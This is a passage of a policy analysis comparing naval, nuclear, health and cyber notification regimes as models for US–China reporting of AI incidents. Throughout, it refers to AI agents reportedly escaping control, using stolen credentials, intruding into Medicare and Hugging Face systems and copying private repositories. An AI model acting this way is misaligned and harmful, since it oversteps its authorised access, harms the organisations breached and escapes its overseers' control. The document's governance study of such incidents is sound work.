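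The American rules on reporting would be easy to copy. OpenAI waited 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion because it wanted more facts, and then wrote to a public inbox. Under a rule like the US Navy's, it would have sent a short message at once to a named person who expected such messages, and a fuller report within three weeks. Errors in the first message would do little harm as long as both sides treated it as provisional and not as a confession. A yearly review could then deal with small incidents before anyone had to discuss a large one, and settle details such as how to address each other's officials.

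Rules of behaviour are harder to transfer to AI because the naval ones depend on what crews can see. A warship flies a flag, so an officer on another ship can usually tell whose it is before an incident starts, and can also see where its guns are pointing. The equivalent for an AI agent might be a digital signature that identifies its developer to every system it contacts. That would help with agents that are working normally, but one that has escaped using stolen credentials may carry no signature, and its victim would have no similar way to identify it. The victim also can't check an explanation as easily as Moscow checked the position of the American carriers. A useful rule would have to apply before an agent escapes, for example by forbidding developers to run hacking tests on machines that can reach the internet, but a rival state can't see whether a laboratory obeys such a rule.

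Naval ships also belong to a state and have a captain. Johnson could tell Kosygin why the aircraft were flying because his own navy had sent them. In the Medicare case, by contrast, nobody at OpenAI knew about the intrusion for about 54 days, and the US government had no independent way to see it. A captain can answer a signal and change course, and his navy can punish him afterwards. A defender could leave a message for an intruding agent, and the agent might well read it, but the defender would have little reason to trust the reply.

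The confidentiality of the naval reviews would also be difficult to reproduce. Two navies could keep a near-collision secret because only their own crews had seen it. An AI incident may involve a private developer, a cloud company, a hospital and patients who have a right to know. Governments could still keep technical discussions private while the basic facts became public, but an official who admitted a mistake to the other side would have to expect questions about it at home.

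## Accident notification after Chernobyl and SARS

A reactor accident or an epidemic can harm people in dozens of countries, so two governments cannot settle it between themselves, as two navies can after a near-collision. The other countries want to know at once, while the country where it began may prefer to wait. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident and the International Health Regulations, which the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) rewrote in 2005, now oblige governments to report such events. The convention followed Chernobyl and the rewritten regulations followed SARS, both of which governments had tried and failed to keep quiet.

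### How Sweden discovered the Chernobyl accident

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told other countries nothing for almost three days. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms sounded at the gates of the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden as employees who had crossed open ground were leaving. The plant's managers found nothing wrong inside the reactor buildings but evacuated everyone they could spare.

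By about 1 pm, Swedish scientists had worked out that the reactor was outside Sweden, according to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986). Sweden's defence research institute ran a network of air filters to check whether other countries were obeying nuclear test bans. The mix of radioactive elements in a filter from Stockholm showed that a reactor had failed. Scientists used weather data to trace the air back over the western Soviet Union, where Chernobyl was one of five candidate sites.

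The Swedish embassy in Moscow then asked the Soviet authorities whether there had been an accident. They denied it, and still did not confirm it when the embassy asked again that afternoon, according to the Kyiv Post. Outside detection forced Moscow to admit the accident that evening, but could not force it to explain what had happened. The announcement was 44 words long, according to *Chernobyl in the News April-May 1986*, a Bowdoin College student project that draws on press reports of the time.

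Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet investigation, later said the delay occurred because officials had not understood the scale of the accident or realized that contamination would cross the border, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986). That may be true of the first hours, but it doesn't explain the denial on 28 April. The authorities had evacuated nearly 50,000 people from the nearby town of Pripyat the day before, and the Swedes had by then told them about the contamination.

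### What the 1986 convention requires

The members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear energy, adopted the convention on 26 September 1986, five months after the accident. The United States, the Soviet Union and 48 other countries signed immediately. The negotiators needed only four months, partly because they could start from existing guidelines. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006) explains that some governments had wanted a binding treaty after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, but the IAEA's members settled for guidelines. The Soviet Union had helped draft them but then did not follow them. Asked what difference a treaty would have made, the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, told reporters that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation".

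The convention is short, and its main duties, in the text published as the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), are these:

- **Trigger (Article 1).** A state must report an accident if radioactive material has escaped or probably will, and if it has crossed or may cross a border in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".
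- **First notice (Article 2).** The state must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and any country that may be affected what happened, when and where. It can contact those countries directly or through the IAEA.
- **Details (Article 5).** The fuller report covers the cause, the size and make-up of the release, the weather, monitoring results and protective measures, as far as the state knows them. Updates must follow. The state can mark information as confidential.
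- **Contacts (Article 7).** Every state must name a contact point that is available at all hours, and the IAEA keeps the list.

The duty covers anyone under a government's jurisdiction or control, so a government can't excuse itself by saying that a private company ran the plant. But the convention sets no deadline in hours and no penalty for failing to report. The government that had the accident also decides whether it matters to other states, and Shcherbina said his colleagues got that decision wrong. The Netherlands wanted states to report any accident that led to emergency measures outside the plant. That would have been a better trigger, since others can check whether an evacuation happened. The conference passed the idea to the IAEA's board for later discussion.

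### Why nuclear weapons stayed outside

The facilities listed in Article 1 include "any nuclear reactor wherever located" but no weapons. Berthold Moser, a lawyer who analysed the convention for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, read it as covering both civil and military reactors. On that reading, a government must report an accident in a submarine's reactor if the release threatens another country, but not an accident with the warheads on board. Moser says weapons were left out because nuclear powers would not accept international rules for their military sector. An accident report might show where a weapon was or how it worked.

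Article 3 says only that states "may" report other accidents. Many governments objected to this gap, and the five recognised nuclear powers, including China, pledged to report weapons accidents likely to affect another country. Egypt cited these pledges in a formal declaration when it ratified the treaty, according to the IAEA. The pledges remain voluntary, however, so a government could break its pledge without violating the treaty.

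An AI agreement would probably also exclude military and intelligence systems. Military and civilian AI are much harder to tell apart than a warhead and a power station, so a government that wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing incident could call it military. A pledge like the one made in 1986, to report any accident that reaches another country whether the system was military or civilian, would make this a little less tempting.

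### A common scale of severity

Governments also needed a way to tell the public how serious an accident was. In 1990 experts convened by the IAEA and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency developed the seven-level International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), in which each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) places Chernobyl at Level 7, Three Mile Island at Level 5, and an event that kills one person by radiation at Level 4.

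The scale also covers near misses. If several safety systems fail and the last one holds, the event can rate as high as Level 3 even though nobody is hurt. Without this rule, almost every failure would score zero, and the scale would not show when a plant had come close to disaster. A severity scale for AI incidents could apply the same rule to an agent that gets past most of its controls.

The IAEA encourages states to report events rated Level 2 or above on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), and events of international public interest, within 24 hours if possible. States can give a provisional rating and correct it later. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has committed to sending such ratings, though it doesn't require plant operators to use the scale. INES is not a formal reporting system, and it excludes military uses and deliberate attacks. It gives governments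 a common vocabulary, but each state rates its own accidents, and the scale includes no way to check whether those ratings are honest.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck Japan and disabled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Japan did not want to hide an accident that the world was watching on television, so Fukushima is a test of whether the notification system works when the government is willing to report. The IAEA (2011) gave its board a timeline of the first hours.

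| Time after the earthquake | Event |
|---|---|
| 56 minutes | The IAEA's own earthquake specialists alert its emergency manager. |
| 1 hour 35 minutes | The IAEA makes first contact with Japan's nuclear regulator. |
| Within 3 hours | Japan sends its first message, which mentions only another plant, Onagawa. |
| 3 hours 59 minutes | Japan's second message mentions Fukushima Daiichi. |

Japan sent its second message two hours after the plant's operator had told the government that it could no longer inject emergency cooling water, which is fairly quick for a country in the middle of a natural disaster. Even so, the IAEA had to call first, and Japan gave its information under the voluntary Article 3 instead of invoking the mandatory duty, although this was one of the two worst reactor accidents in history. The mandatory duty is weakest early in an accident, when a warning is most useful, because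 it depends on predicting whether a release will matter to another country, and officials could hardly know that on the first afternoon.

The severity rating came later still, on 18 March, when Japan provisionally rated the damage at Level 5 (Dalton, 2011, *Fukushima-Daiichi Events Provisionally Rated INES Level 5*). In April the regulator combined three reactors into one event and raised the rating to Level 7, the same as Chernobyl, although it estimated the release at about a tenth of Chernobyl's (NucNet, *Fukushima-Daiichi INES Rating Increased To Level 7*). A two-level increase after a month can look like a cover-up even when it results from better data.

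Other countries could at least check with their own radiation measurements, which 37 of them sent to the IAEA from 22 March. But the agency's formal role was largely limited to passing on what the affected state had confirmed, as Buglova noted in a presentation on the lessons of the response. Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, told its board that the framework reflected "the realities of the 1980s", according to Diplomatic Courier's *Fukushima, Chernobyl, and UN-Sponsored Nuclear Safety Reforms*.

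### SARS and the International Health Regulations

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) appeared in Guangdong province in southern China in November 2002. The health regulations then in force required states to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no legal duty to report a new disease. It told WHO about the outbreak in February 2003, after rumours had spread online, and reported 305 cases and five deaths. In April a military doctor, Jiang Yanyong, revealed that Beijing's hospitals had far more SARS patients than officials admitted. China dismissed its health minister and the mayor of Beijing. The disease reached more than two dozen countries and killed 774 people.

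WHO's members had been revising the regulations slowly since 1995, and after SARS they finished within two years. The new version covers any event that might become an international emergency. A single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human influenza must always be reported. For anything else, officials answer four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
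- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. This suits the early stage of an outbreak, because officials can know that something is unusual before they know how dangerous it is.

WHO can also act on news reports, messages from doctors and other unofficial sources. It asks the government concerned to verify them, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours. If the government refuses to cooperate, WHO may share the information with other states when the risk justifies doing so. The 1986 convention gives the IAEA no comparable power.

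### The early reporting of COVID-19

On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China found a notice about a pneumonia of unknown cause on the website of Wuhan's health commission. An online disease-reporting service had also picked up the news. On 1 January WHO asked China to verify it, and on 3 January it received a reply describing 44 cases. The reply came later than the regulations allow, but the rule on unofficial reports had worked, since WHO requested verification within a day.

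Later information came more slowly. The first genome of the virus became public on 11 January, although Chinese laboratories had sequenced it more than a week earlier. Wuhan police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues. China confirmed that the virus was spreading between people on 20 January, a week after Thailand had reported the first case abroad. According to recordings obtained by the Associated Press, WHO officials complained in private that China was withholding data while the organisation praised China in public. WHO could not force China to share more, and probably feared that criticism would lead China to restrict the access it had.

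In 2021, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by former heads of government from New Zealand and Liberia, found that China could have acted more forcefully in January 2020 and that WHO could have declared an international emergency on 22 January instead of 30 January. The panel also blamed other governments, most of which wasted February waiting to see what would happen. Earlier notice would therefore have helped only the governments prepared to use it. A separate committee that reviewed the International Health Regulations found that much of the text was sound but compliance was poor.

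The panel wanted WHO to be able to publish information on dangerous outbreaks immediately, without a government's approval. Governments did not give it that power. The amendments they adopted in June 2024, in force since 19 September 2025, add a higher alert level, called a "pandemic emergency", and require states to name an authority to carry out the regulations. They leave the basic duty to notify largely unchanged.

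The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, so they don't bind it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr argued that they would let WHO interfere in American policy. WHO replied that it has no power to order lockdowns or travel bans. The United States also left WHO in January 2026. Four years earlier, under President Joe Biden, it had proposed tighter deadlines for governments to answer WHO's questions about outbreaks. Washington presumably still wants early warning from China, but it is less willing to work through an international body to get it.

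### Has AI had its Chernobyl?

Chernobyl and SARS made the Soviet and Chinese governments, respectively, look dishonest and incompetent, and that changed which international agreements they were willing to sign. Within a month of the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was calling for an international regime for safe nuclear energy.

The AI intrusions of 2026 have embarrassed OpenAI much more than any government, though they have led Australia to plan compulsory reporting. China has had no publicly known accident of its own, and its leaders can still treat the problem as American. A larger accident might change that, but it might also lead each side to blame the other. If a chance to agree on notification rules comes, it will probably be brief, so it would help to have a draft ready, as the IAEA did in 1986.

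The health regulations offer a usable model for deciding when a government must notify others. If a government had to answer similar questions about the Medicare intrusion, it would answer yes to two, which is enough to require notice under the regulations. The harm was small, but the event was unusual and had already crossed a border. The regulations expect national authorities to assess urgent reports within 48 hours and then give notice within 24 hours. OpenAI had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, so under the same deadlines Australia would have heard by about 15 August instead of 10 September.

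Such a rule would also have to specify which government must report. A reactor stays in one country, but an American company's AI agent may run on servers in Singapore for a customer in Brazil. The launching state has this duty for nuclear-powered satellites, and a similar rule could make the developer's home state responsible for reporting AI incidents. That rule would be hard to apply to an open-weight model that outsiders have modified.

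### The effect of outside detection

Hiding an accident makes sense only if it is likely to stay hidden. Suppose a government that reports an accident loses 10 units from embarrassment and claims. If it stays silent and others find out, it loses the same 10 plus another 15 from lost trust. If the probability of discovery is *d*, the expected loss from silence is 25*d*, so the government should report if *d* is above 40%. Once the radioactive cloud from Chernobyl had reached Sweden, *d* was close to 100%. If *d* were only 5%, the loss of trust would have to exceed 190 units for reporting to be the better choice.

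AI accidents can fall anywhere in this range. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its systems within days, while Australia might never have found the one at Medicare. A failure inside a laboratory is even harder to detect. No outsider could have seen OpenAI's agents take control of an internal system shortly before the Hugging Face intrusion, though a warning then would have been more useful than any later one. Radiation from a damaged reactor drifts abroad even if the government doesn't disclose the accident, but a runaway agent leaves no trace abroad until it reaches someone else's computer.

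Sweden detected the Chernobyl accident with filters built to catch nuclear tests. Governments and companies already monitor their networks for spies and criminals, and this monitoring will also detect some runaway AI agents. But it seldom reveals the source as readily as wind data did for Sweden.

People sometimes report what instruments miss. Jiang and Li were doctors who saw patients that officials did not want to count. Engineers at an AI developer or a cloud company could play a similar role, which is a reason for each country to protect staff who report accidents. Such protection is unlikely to achieve much in China, where staff who speak up risk a reprimand like Li's, and American staff may be bound by secrecy rules if their work is for the military.

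### A neutral recipient and the price of honesty

Reporting to the IAEA or WHO is easier than reporting to a rival. Each organisation has a staffed office and a current list of contacts, and it shares reports with all its members, so a report doesn't look like a concession to one country. It can also ask an awkward question on behalf of a government that would rather not accuse a rival directly. Neither body is independent of its members, as WHO's private complaints in January 2020 show.

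No body like the IAEA exists to receive reports of AI incidents. The United States and China might not trust one with technical details, but they would need little trust in one that handled only the basic facts and the contact list. The 1986 convention lets a state warn its neighbours directly or through the IAEA, and an AI agreement could offer the same choice.

States can also be punished for reporting honestly. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant of COVID-19 on 24 November 2021, soon after its scientists identified it. Within days the United States, Britain and many other countries restricted travel from southern Africa, although Omicron was already present in Europe. South Africa's government complained that it was being punished for its skill at detecting variants. The health regulations require states to justify such restrictions to WHO, but a state whose reasons are poor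 faces no penalty.

In the example above, suppose that other countries respond to any known accident with a trade ban that costs the government another 20 units. Reporting now costs 30 units and being found out costs 45, so the government should report only if the chance of discovery is above 67%. The ban makes silence more attractive because it applies whether the government reports the accident or is caught hiding it.

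The 1986 convention left out liability, which probably helped it pass in four months. West European governments put their losses from Chernobyl at hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly for contaminated food, and the Soviet Union refused to consider compensation.

Governments would be strongly tempted to punish a country that reported an AI accident. An American notice that a model had escaped could give Beijing a reason to restrict American software, and a Chinese notice could give Washington a reason to ban Chinese models, which some American politicians already want to do. Neither government is likely to promise never to restrict the other's technology. They could more plausibly agree not to use a notice itself as grounds for new restrictions for a fixed period, say 90 days, unless the danger was continuing. A country that wanted to retaliate could still find another pretext, but it could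 not cite the notice.

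## The 2015 US–China pledge on commercial cyber theft

In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal companies' designs over the internet for commercial gain, even though the victim of such a theft may never notice it and the thief can deny it. Chinese intrusions into American companies had already begun to fall by then. They stayed at a lower level for about two years before American officials reported a resurgence, and it is still unclear how much of the fall was due to the pledge.

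### What the two presidents promised

The White House's *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015) contains the main commitment, that neither government "will conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" with the aim of giving companies or industries a competitive edge. Intellectual property here includes trade secrets and similar private business data. The *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains the same wording, so the two sides at least agreed on what they had promised.

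The promise depends on who is behind a theft and what they want the data for. These hypothetical cases show where it stops.

| What a government does | Does the pledge forbid it? |
|---|---|
| Hacks a chipmaker and gives the designs to a domestic competitor | Yes |
| Knowingly supports a contractor who does the same | Yes |
| Steals fighter-jet plans from a defence company for its own air force | No |
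| Copies another government's personnel files | No |
| Fails to notice that a local gang sells stolen designs to local firms | No |

The fourth case had happened shortly before the pledge. In 2015 the United States discovered that hackers had taken records on about 22 million people from its Office of Personnel Management, and American officials suspected China. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did". American agencies would have liked to take similar records from China, and the pledge did not prohibit either country from this kind of spying.

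The two governments also promised to answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, to cooperate in investigating it and to report on their progress. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how well this was working. Officials could use a hotline for "the escalation of issues" that arose from the requests, which seems to mean passing a stuck request to someone more senior, so the hotline was more for problems with police cooperation than for crises.

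Obama called the pledge a "common understanding" (Spetalnick and Martina, 2015, *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary*). It was not a treaty, and it had no inspections or agreed penalty.

### The pressure before the pledge

Washington had complained about Chinese hacking for years with little effect. In February 2013, the security company Mandiant published evidence that a Chinese military unit had long been stealing secrets from companies. Edward Snowden's leaks about American spying soon weakened Washington's position. American officials answered that their agencies spied for national security and did not pass secrets to American companies, but Beijing had little reason to accept that distinction.

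FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) lists the steps the United States then took to deter Chinese commercial cyber theft. In May 2014 prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, the first such charges against employees of a foreign government. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on hackers and those who helped them. By the end of August, newspapers were reporting that his administration was preparing to use the order against Chinese companies.

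Xi was due in Washington in late September. On 16 September, Obama called the alleged theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*. By then, Beijing had sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington for several days of talks, and the two sides agreed on the text just in time for the visit.

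The narrow wording made agreement much easier. China had always denied stealing commercial secrets, so it could promise not to do so without admitting anything. The United States gave up nothing it said it was doing. But the two sides had little shared interest in the main promise, since China was mostly the accused and the United States mostly the victim. China's clearest reasons to agree were to avoid sanctions and have a successful state visit.

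### Counting hidden intrusions

FireEye published the best-known figures in June 2016. It studied 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state, and found that they had broken into victims' networks 262 times since early 2013. Of these break-ins, 182 were in the United States and 80 in other countries. The evidence came from break-ins FireEye had investigated, networks it monitored for clients, and data from its products.

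According to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016), FireEye's monthly count of "active" intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. Because the count was of active intrusions, it presumably included a long one in every month that it lasted. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the fall at 90% over two years and said that security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its word.

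FireEye itself was more careful, dating the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. But it noticed a further drop just before Xi's visit, possibly because someone in China wanted to avoid embarrassment.

The 90% figure probably also exaggerates the fall, because victims take time to discover intruders. Mandiant put the median delay for 2015 at 146 days. If 70 intrusions were active every month and victims discovered half of the undetected ones every 146 days, then by June 2016 FireEye would have known about roughly 68 of those active in April 2014, but only about nine of those active in May 2016. Its count would have fallen steeply without any change in Chinese hacking.

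The real effect was probably smaller, because FireEye's products catch some intrusions immediately. It also can't explain the start of the decline, since victims had almost two years to discover intrusions from the second half of 2014. The early decline is therefore more reliable than the very low numbers at the end.

FireEye could also see only what its customers let it see. A report by OSAC, a body that advises American businesses on security abroad, raised the possibility that FireEye had lost sight of some Chinese activity, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *State Department Report Says Chinese Cyber Attacks ‘Ongoing’*.

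### Did China break the pledge at once?

CrowdStrike, a competitor of FireEye, thought that the attacks had hardly paused. It reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to enter at least seven American companies, five in technology and two in pharmaceuticals, in the three weeks after the deal. The first attempt came on 26 September, the day after the announcement. CrowdStrike's software blocked all the attempts, according to *China tried to hack U.S. firms even after cyber pact* (Menn, 2015). CrowdStrike argued that hacking such firms was mainly useful for stealing trade secrets.

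This was weak evidence of a broken promise. CrowdStrike identified the hackers partly by their servers and software, including Derusbi, a program seen in earlier attacks. Such clues can link one intrusion to another, but by themselves they don't show whether a government ordered or knowingly supported it, which is what the pledge covers. CrowdStrike's co-founder, Dmitri Alperovitch, told eWEEK that his company had no specific information about the chain of command. A new order might also take more than a day to reach every hacker. FireEye called it "premature" to conclude that the activity was economic espionage. Carr (2015), in *How “Hat-tribution” on China Has Harmed U.S. National Policymaking*, went further and argued that the Chinese government might well be keeping its word.

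FireEye had the same difficulty with the intrusions it found after the pledge. In spring 2016, Chinese groups entered the networks of four semiconductor companies, but FireEye did not see them take any data. Another group collected files on navigation software from an American technology company. Such software could guide a missile or improve a commercial product, and FireEye said a theft like this was hard to classify without knowing how the thief would use the data.

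American intelligence officials agreed that hacking had declined. In 2017 Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate that Chinese activity was continuing "at volumes significantly lower" than before September 2015, as CyberScoop reported. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace* (2018) describes a similar decline and adds that most of the Chinese operations detected against private industry targeted defence contractors, or technology and communications firms that serve government and business networks. The pledge did not cover spying on defence contractors for military purposes, so it probably allowed some of this activity.

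### Why the intrusions fell

The pledge can't have started a decline that began more than a year earlier. American pressure fits the timing better, because the decline began within months of prosecutors charging the five officers in May 2014. The Strategist, an Australian policy journal, suggests that such detailed public accusations may have shown Beijing how much the Americans could see.

Xi also had his own reasons to curb the hacking. He was tightening control of the armed forces and punishing corruption, and The Strategist notes that some military units may have been stealing secrets as a sideline. If so, senior leaders may not have known the full extent of the hacking, and stopping it would have served Xi even without a deal. But the largest reorganisation came too late to explain the start of the decline. China created its Strategic Support Force, which took over military cyber operations,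 on 31 December 2015.

Better concealment is the hardest explanation to test. A press report excerpted by China Digital Times (2016) summarised FireEye's findings as fewer attacks by more skilful hackers who chose their targets carefully and covered their tracks. Later cases partly support this. The counterintelligence centre describes how the hacking group APT10 broke into companies that run computer systems for other businesses, which gave it a way into their clients' systems. A client would see only a login from a trusted supplier, so a count of break-ins at individual companies could miss many of these intrusions.

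FireEye found no sign that all the groups changed their behaviour at the same time. One group used the same tools against chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States from mid-2014 to June 2016. Another replaced many of its tools after a report exposed one of them. A third apparently stopped attacking American organisations but still used American servers to break into organisations in Taiwan, India and Japan. A single order from Beijing to stop, or to hide better, would probably have produced a more uniform pattern.

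American pressure and Xi's reforms therefore seem the most likely causes of the initial decline. The pledge may have helped keep the numbers down afterwards by giving Beijing a public commitment to uphold and a way to avoid sanctions. Concealment probably also accounts for part of the apparent decline, but nobody outside the hacking groups could say how much.

### How it broke down

The ministers met in December 2015 and twice in 2016. After the first meeting, China's state news agency said an investigation had found that criminals, not the state, had stolen the American personnel files. Washington had no good way to check this. The Trump administration held a successor meeting in October 2017, where both sides reaffirmed the pledge, but it seems to have been the last. There is little public evidence that the hotline ever helped settle a serious dispute.

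In November 2017 American prosecutors charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security firm, with hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and the navigation company Trimble. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, prosecutors alleged that the three had acted for commercial advantage and private gain. The prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese government, so the charges alone did not show that China had broken its pledge.

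The US government made that accusation in March 2018, when a presidential memorandum in the Federal Register (2018) stated that China "conducts and supports" intrusions into American companies and ordered action on tariffs. That November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, was asked whether China was violating the agreement. He replied, "We think they are," but said attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015, Reuters reported. Bloomberg quoted him as saying that China's behaviour had eroded over the past year. In December American prosecutors charged two members of APT10 and linked them to China's Ministry of State Security, which had been listed as a participant in the 2015 dialogue.

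The 2018 tariffs probably made the pledge harder to restore, though they came too late to cause the first breaches, since Joyce dated the deterioration to about late 2017. In 2015 Beijing could hope to avoid sanctions by restraining its hackers. But hacking was only one of four complaints behind the tariffs, along with rules that pressed American companies to hand over technology, so keeping the promise on hacking would no longer have been enough to end them.

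The dispute now extends to AI. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity vendor, claimed in 2026 that China uses cyber espionage as industrial policy to close the gap in AI. Even if that is right, the 2015 wording would be difficult to apply. A stolen frontier model could be equally useful to a Chinese company and the Chinese army, and Beijing could always say it wanted the model for the army.

### The US–Russian link and the UN norms

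The United States had already set up a cyber channel with Russia. In June 2013 Obama and President Vladimir Putin agreed to use their countries' Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers for urgent questions about cyber incidents. These offices in Washington and Moscow had exchanged notices about missiles since the late 1980s, so the new channel already had trained staff on duty at all hours. The two presidents also agreed on a direct telephone line between senior security officials.

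On 31 October 2016, eight days before the American presidential election, the Obama administration used the link to warn Moscow against interfering, reportedly the first time it had been used for a serious cyber matter. American intelligence agencies had already publicly blamed Russia for stealing emails from political organisations. Moscow's reply was noncommittal. Officials saw no major attack on voting systems on election day, but stolen emails kept appearing online until the vote, and it is impossible to say whether the message changed any Russian plans. The link was meant to clear up misunderstandings, but Washington believed it already understood what Russia was doing.

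In July 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on a broader set of eleven voluntary norms for states in cyberspace. Under these norms, for example, states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. They should also respond to reasonable requests for help from a country whose infrastructure is under attack. The White House and Beijing both welcomed the group's report in their 2015 texts.

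UN members added a directory of contact points in May 2024. More than 100 governments have named diplomats or technical staff whom others can reach during an incident, and the UN regularly tests whether they answer messages. In July 2025 the members agreed to replace their temporary working group with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, and scheduled its first meetings for 2026. It takes over the eleven norms and the directory, and it decides by consensus, so any large power can block a stricter rule. The directory is probably the more useful part for AI, because OpenAI's email to a public inbox showed how much time a company can lose when it doesn't know whom to contact.

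### When neither government meant it

The 2015 pledge suggests that rivals can agree to limit covert acts if the rule is narrow enough and one side can heavily punish violations. Private companies can then do much of the monitoring. FireEye and CrowdStrike could publish their findings without exposing American spies, though each saw only its own customers' networks and had a commercial interest in what it reported. The pledge was still worthwhile, even if its effects lasted only a few years.

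The pledge's central test is whether a government ordered or knew about a theft, which doesn't fit AI accidents. OpenAI's agents copied four private code repositories from Hugging Face. If they had taken them from a Chinese company instead, the company would have lost about as much as in a deliberate theft, but the US government would not have broken the 2015 pledge, because it neither ordered the intrusion nor knew about it. A rule for AI would have to cover what a government does once it learns that a system from its country has broken in somewhere. The pledge's promises to answer requests and report on investigations would suit AI accidents better than its ban on theft.

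The word "knowingly" would also leave a loophole, because a government that never asks its developers about escaped agents can truthfully say it didn't know. Australia's plan to make companies report such breaches would close this loophole at home, and rivals could promise each other to pass similar laws.

The threat of sanctions can deter a government from ordering a theft, but not from an accident it doesn't know about. Threats can push a government to supervise its companies more closely, but they also give it more reason to hide accidents. Washington was the one complaining in 2015, but the publicly known AI intrusions of 2026 came from American companies, so Beijing could become the side making threats.

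Private monitors would still help, though they may find AI agents harder to identify than human hackers. FireEye used clues such as the language settings in malicious software and the hackers' working hours. An AI agent can work around the clock and write new tools for each target. The developer would then hold the best evidence, so monitors would need records from the side they suspect.

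## US–China government talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in May 2024, let them lapse for two years and revived them in 2026. That September they agreed to set up an incident channel. Unlike the 2015 pledge on hacking, the agreement forbids nothing, so neither government would break it by spying. Their summit statements each contain only one sentence about the channel, and officials have made many of their promises since then in speeches and television interviews.

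### Geneva, May 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start AI talks when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, from Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which included senior officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, with support from the science and industry ministries, the internet regulator and the main economic planning agency.

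Geopolitechs infers from this that the Americans wanted a specialised discussion of AI risks and misuse, while the Chinese seemed to see the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had done before. The Chinese approach probably made the talks easier to start, but it could also make them easier to stop. Beijing suspended climate cooperation in 2022, among other measures, to punish Washington for Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

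The American delegation also complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on its country's AI industry, including export controls on chips. The two sides issued no joint statement and started no joint project, though both described the meeting as constructive.

### The nuclear statement of November 2024

Biden and Xi last met as presidents in Lima in November 2024. The White House announced that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in the newsletter aisafetychina, the Geneva talks produced this agreement.

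The promise rules out only a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself. An AI system could still read the radar data and warn a president that missiles are on the way. The president would decide whether to launch, but with only minutes to do so and perhaps little evidence besides the machine's warning. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He would rather have the two countries agree on red lines and detailed risk controls, and then bring in Britain, France and Russia.

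Neither government can inspect the other's command system, but this promise hardly needs checking. Each leader has good reason to keep the decision in human hands whatever the rival does, because a faulty machine could start a war that destroys the leader's own country. The statement is therefore weak evidence that the two governments would keep a promise they had reason to break, such as one to disclose embarrassing accidents.

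### The pause and the Beijing summit

The two governments never held a second round of talks, although Geopolitechs had reported that they had agreed to one. The Biden administration had eight months left after Geneva, and the Trump administration showed little interest at first. For most of the next two years, the two governments argued about chips and access to computing power instead.

The talks revived when President Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The White House had not formally announced it by then, but Trump and Treasury Secretary Bessent had both discussed it on television. Trump told Fox News that it was "a little hard" to propose guardrails to a competitor, but added that "we want to have some guardrails". Bessent wanted to keep the most powerful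 models away from non-state actors.

Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, or by about 10 July. According to Asia Times, Reuters reported on 21 July that the talks were still planned. The two governments announced a dialogue at their September summit, though by China's account they had already agreed on it in May.

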